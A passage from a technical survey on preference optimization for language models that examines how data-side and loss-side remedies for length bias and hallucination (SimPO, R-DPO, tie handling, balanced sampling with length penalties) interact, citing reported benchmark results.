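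Lee and colleagues suggest that the jump on Llama came from steadier training. SimPO can make large, erratic updates on responses to which the model assigns low probability, and the selected responses were more probable to begin with. If they are right, the selection repaired a weakness in SimPO that DPO, which uses a reference model, did not share. Results on the random third support this, since SimPO barely improved on the untreated model's 3.95% while DPO still improved a good deal.

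The size of the jump is less certain. Selecting data by GPT-4's existing ratings instead of similarity to GPT-4o's answers gave SimPO a win rate of only 16.3%, slightly worse than using all the data. The figures reported for SimPO's repeat runs match the DPO results, so the 25.2% appears to come from a single run. The win rates are also not adjusted for length, so some of the gain could come from padding. On MT-Bench, the combination's win rate was 50.9%, compared with 49.4% for DPO on all the data.

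### When both remedies remove the same length signal

Combining remedies is riskier for length than for hallucination, because an answer can be too short but can't have too few errors. The risk depends on how the algorithmic remedy works. In a hypothetical example, the original labels give 0.010 points of reward for each extra token. One data-side remedy halves that reward, and another removes it. One loss subtracts a fixed amount per token, as R-DPO does, set here at 0.010. Another halves whatever preference for length the model would learn from the data.

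| Reward per extra token | Ordinary loss | Fixed penalty | Loss that halves the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Data remedy halves the bias | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Data remedy removes the bias | 0 | −0.010 | 0 |

The fixed penalty is right for the original labels but too strong for the improved ones, so a developer should retune it after correcting the labels. The second loss can't overcorrect, but its effect shrinks as the data improves.

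Under ordinary DPO, ties (pairs of equally good responses with random labels) have less effect as the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards shrinks. Moya and colleagues showed that the push from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is that difference. If another remedy has already reduced $m$ from 2 to 0.5, the push falls by about two thirds, and at zero it vanishes. For the same reason, training on one tie weakens the push from a similar one, so their effects overlap. Moya and colleagues call changes to the data and to the objective complementary, but they tested ties only with the ordinary DPO loss.

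Ties lose this safeguard if R-DPO's length term applies to them too. The loss on a tie is then lowest when $m + \alpha d = 0$, where $d$ is the difference in length and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100 extra tokens, training pulls the longer response's implicit reward to 1 point below the shorter one's, although the two are equally good. Applying the length term only to the ordinary pairs would avoid this, but a penalty tuned without ties could still be too strong.

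#### Balanced sampling with a length penalty

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined balancing with a penalty in the reward models that select the pairs, but trained the final model with ordinary DPO. They labelled each UltraFeedback pair on just one of four criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness, and trained a small reward model to judge each criterion. They kept the 30% of pairs on which scores on the other criteria agreed most with the label.

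Reward models that favour long responses would distort this choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained them on a more even mix of pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses, and added a penalty of strength $\rho$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \rho\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

They subtracted the same length term again when using the scores. As printed, these two steps cancel if training runs long enough, because the loss fits an ordinary reward model to the score minus $\rho$ times length, and the selection uses that same difference. The penalty can still matter in a short run, since the corrected score starts out favouring short responses and training only gradually undoes this.

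With balancing and no penalty, the final Qwen2.5-7B model won 11.70% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Adding a moderate penalty ($\rho = 0.001$) raised the win rate to 13.81%, but a strong one ($\rho = 0.1$) raised it only to 11.85%, which is the pattern that overshooting would produce. On a second dataset, HelpSteer, the win rate was 6.9% without the penalty and between 7.4% and 7.7% at every strength tried.

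The penalty was never tested without balancing, so these results cannot show whether the two add up. When Zhang and colleagues removed both corrections in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the average win score fell only from 1.24 to 1.19, where 1 means equal to a baseline model. Win rates also don't measure answer length.

#### Other combinations

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* measures length but tests its system prompts and R-DPO only separately. The clearest sign of interference comes from combining two algorithmic remedies in reinforcement learning for mathematics and science problems. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) describes a method that shortened answers when added to GRPO. When added to DAPO, a related algorithm that already penalizes long answers, the method lengthened them by 13% on average, from 4,920 to 5,563 tokens, while accuracy rose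 by 0.4 points. The paper suggests that the two mechanisms may conflict.

A remedy for hallucination can also make responses longer or shorter. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) selects a model's own responses by how consistent their facts are. The chosen responses were usually shorter than the rejected ones for Phi-3 and longer for Llama 3. A length penalty would therefore reinforce the preference for shorter responses in Phi-3's pairs and counteract the preference for longer ones in Llama 3's. Balancing the lengths in these pairs raised the number of claims per answer, which helps when completeness matters.
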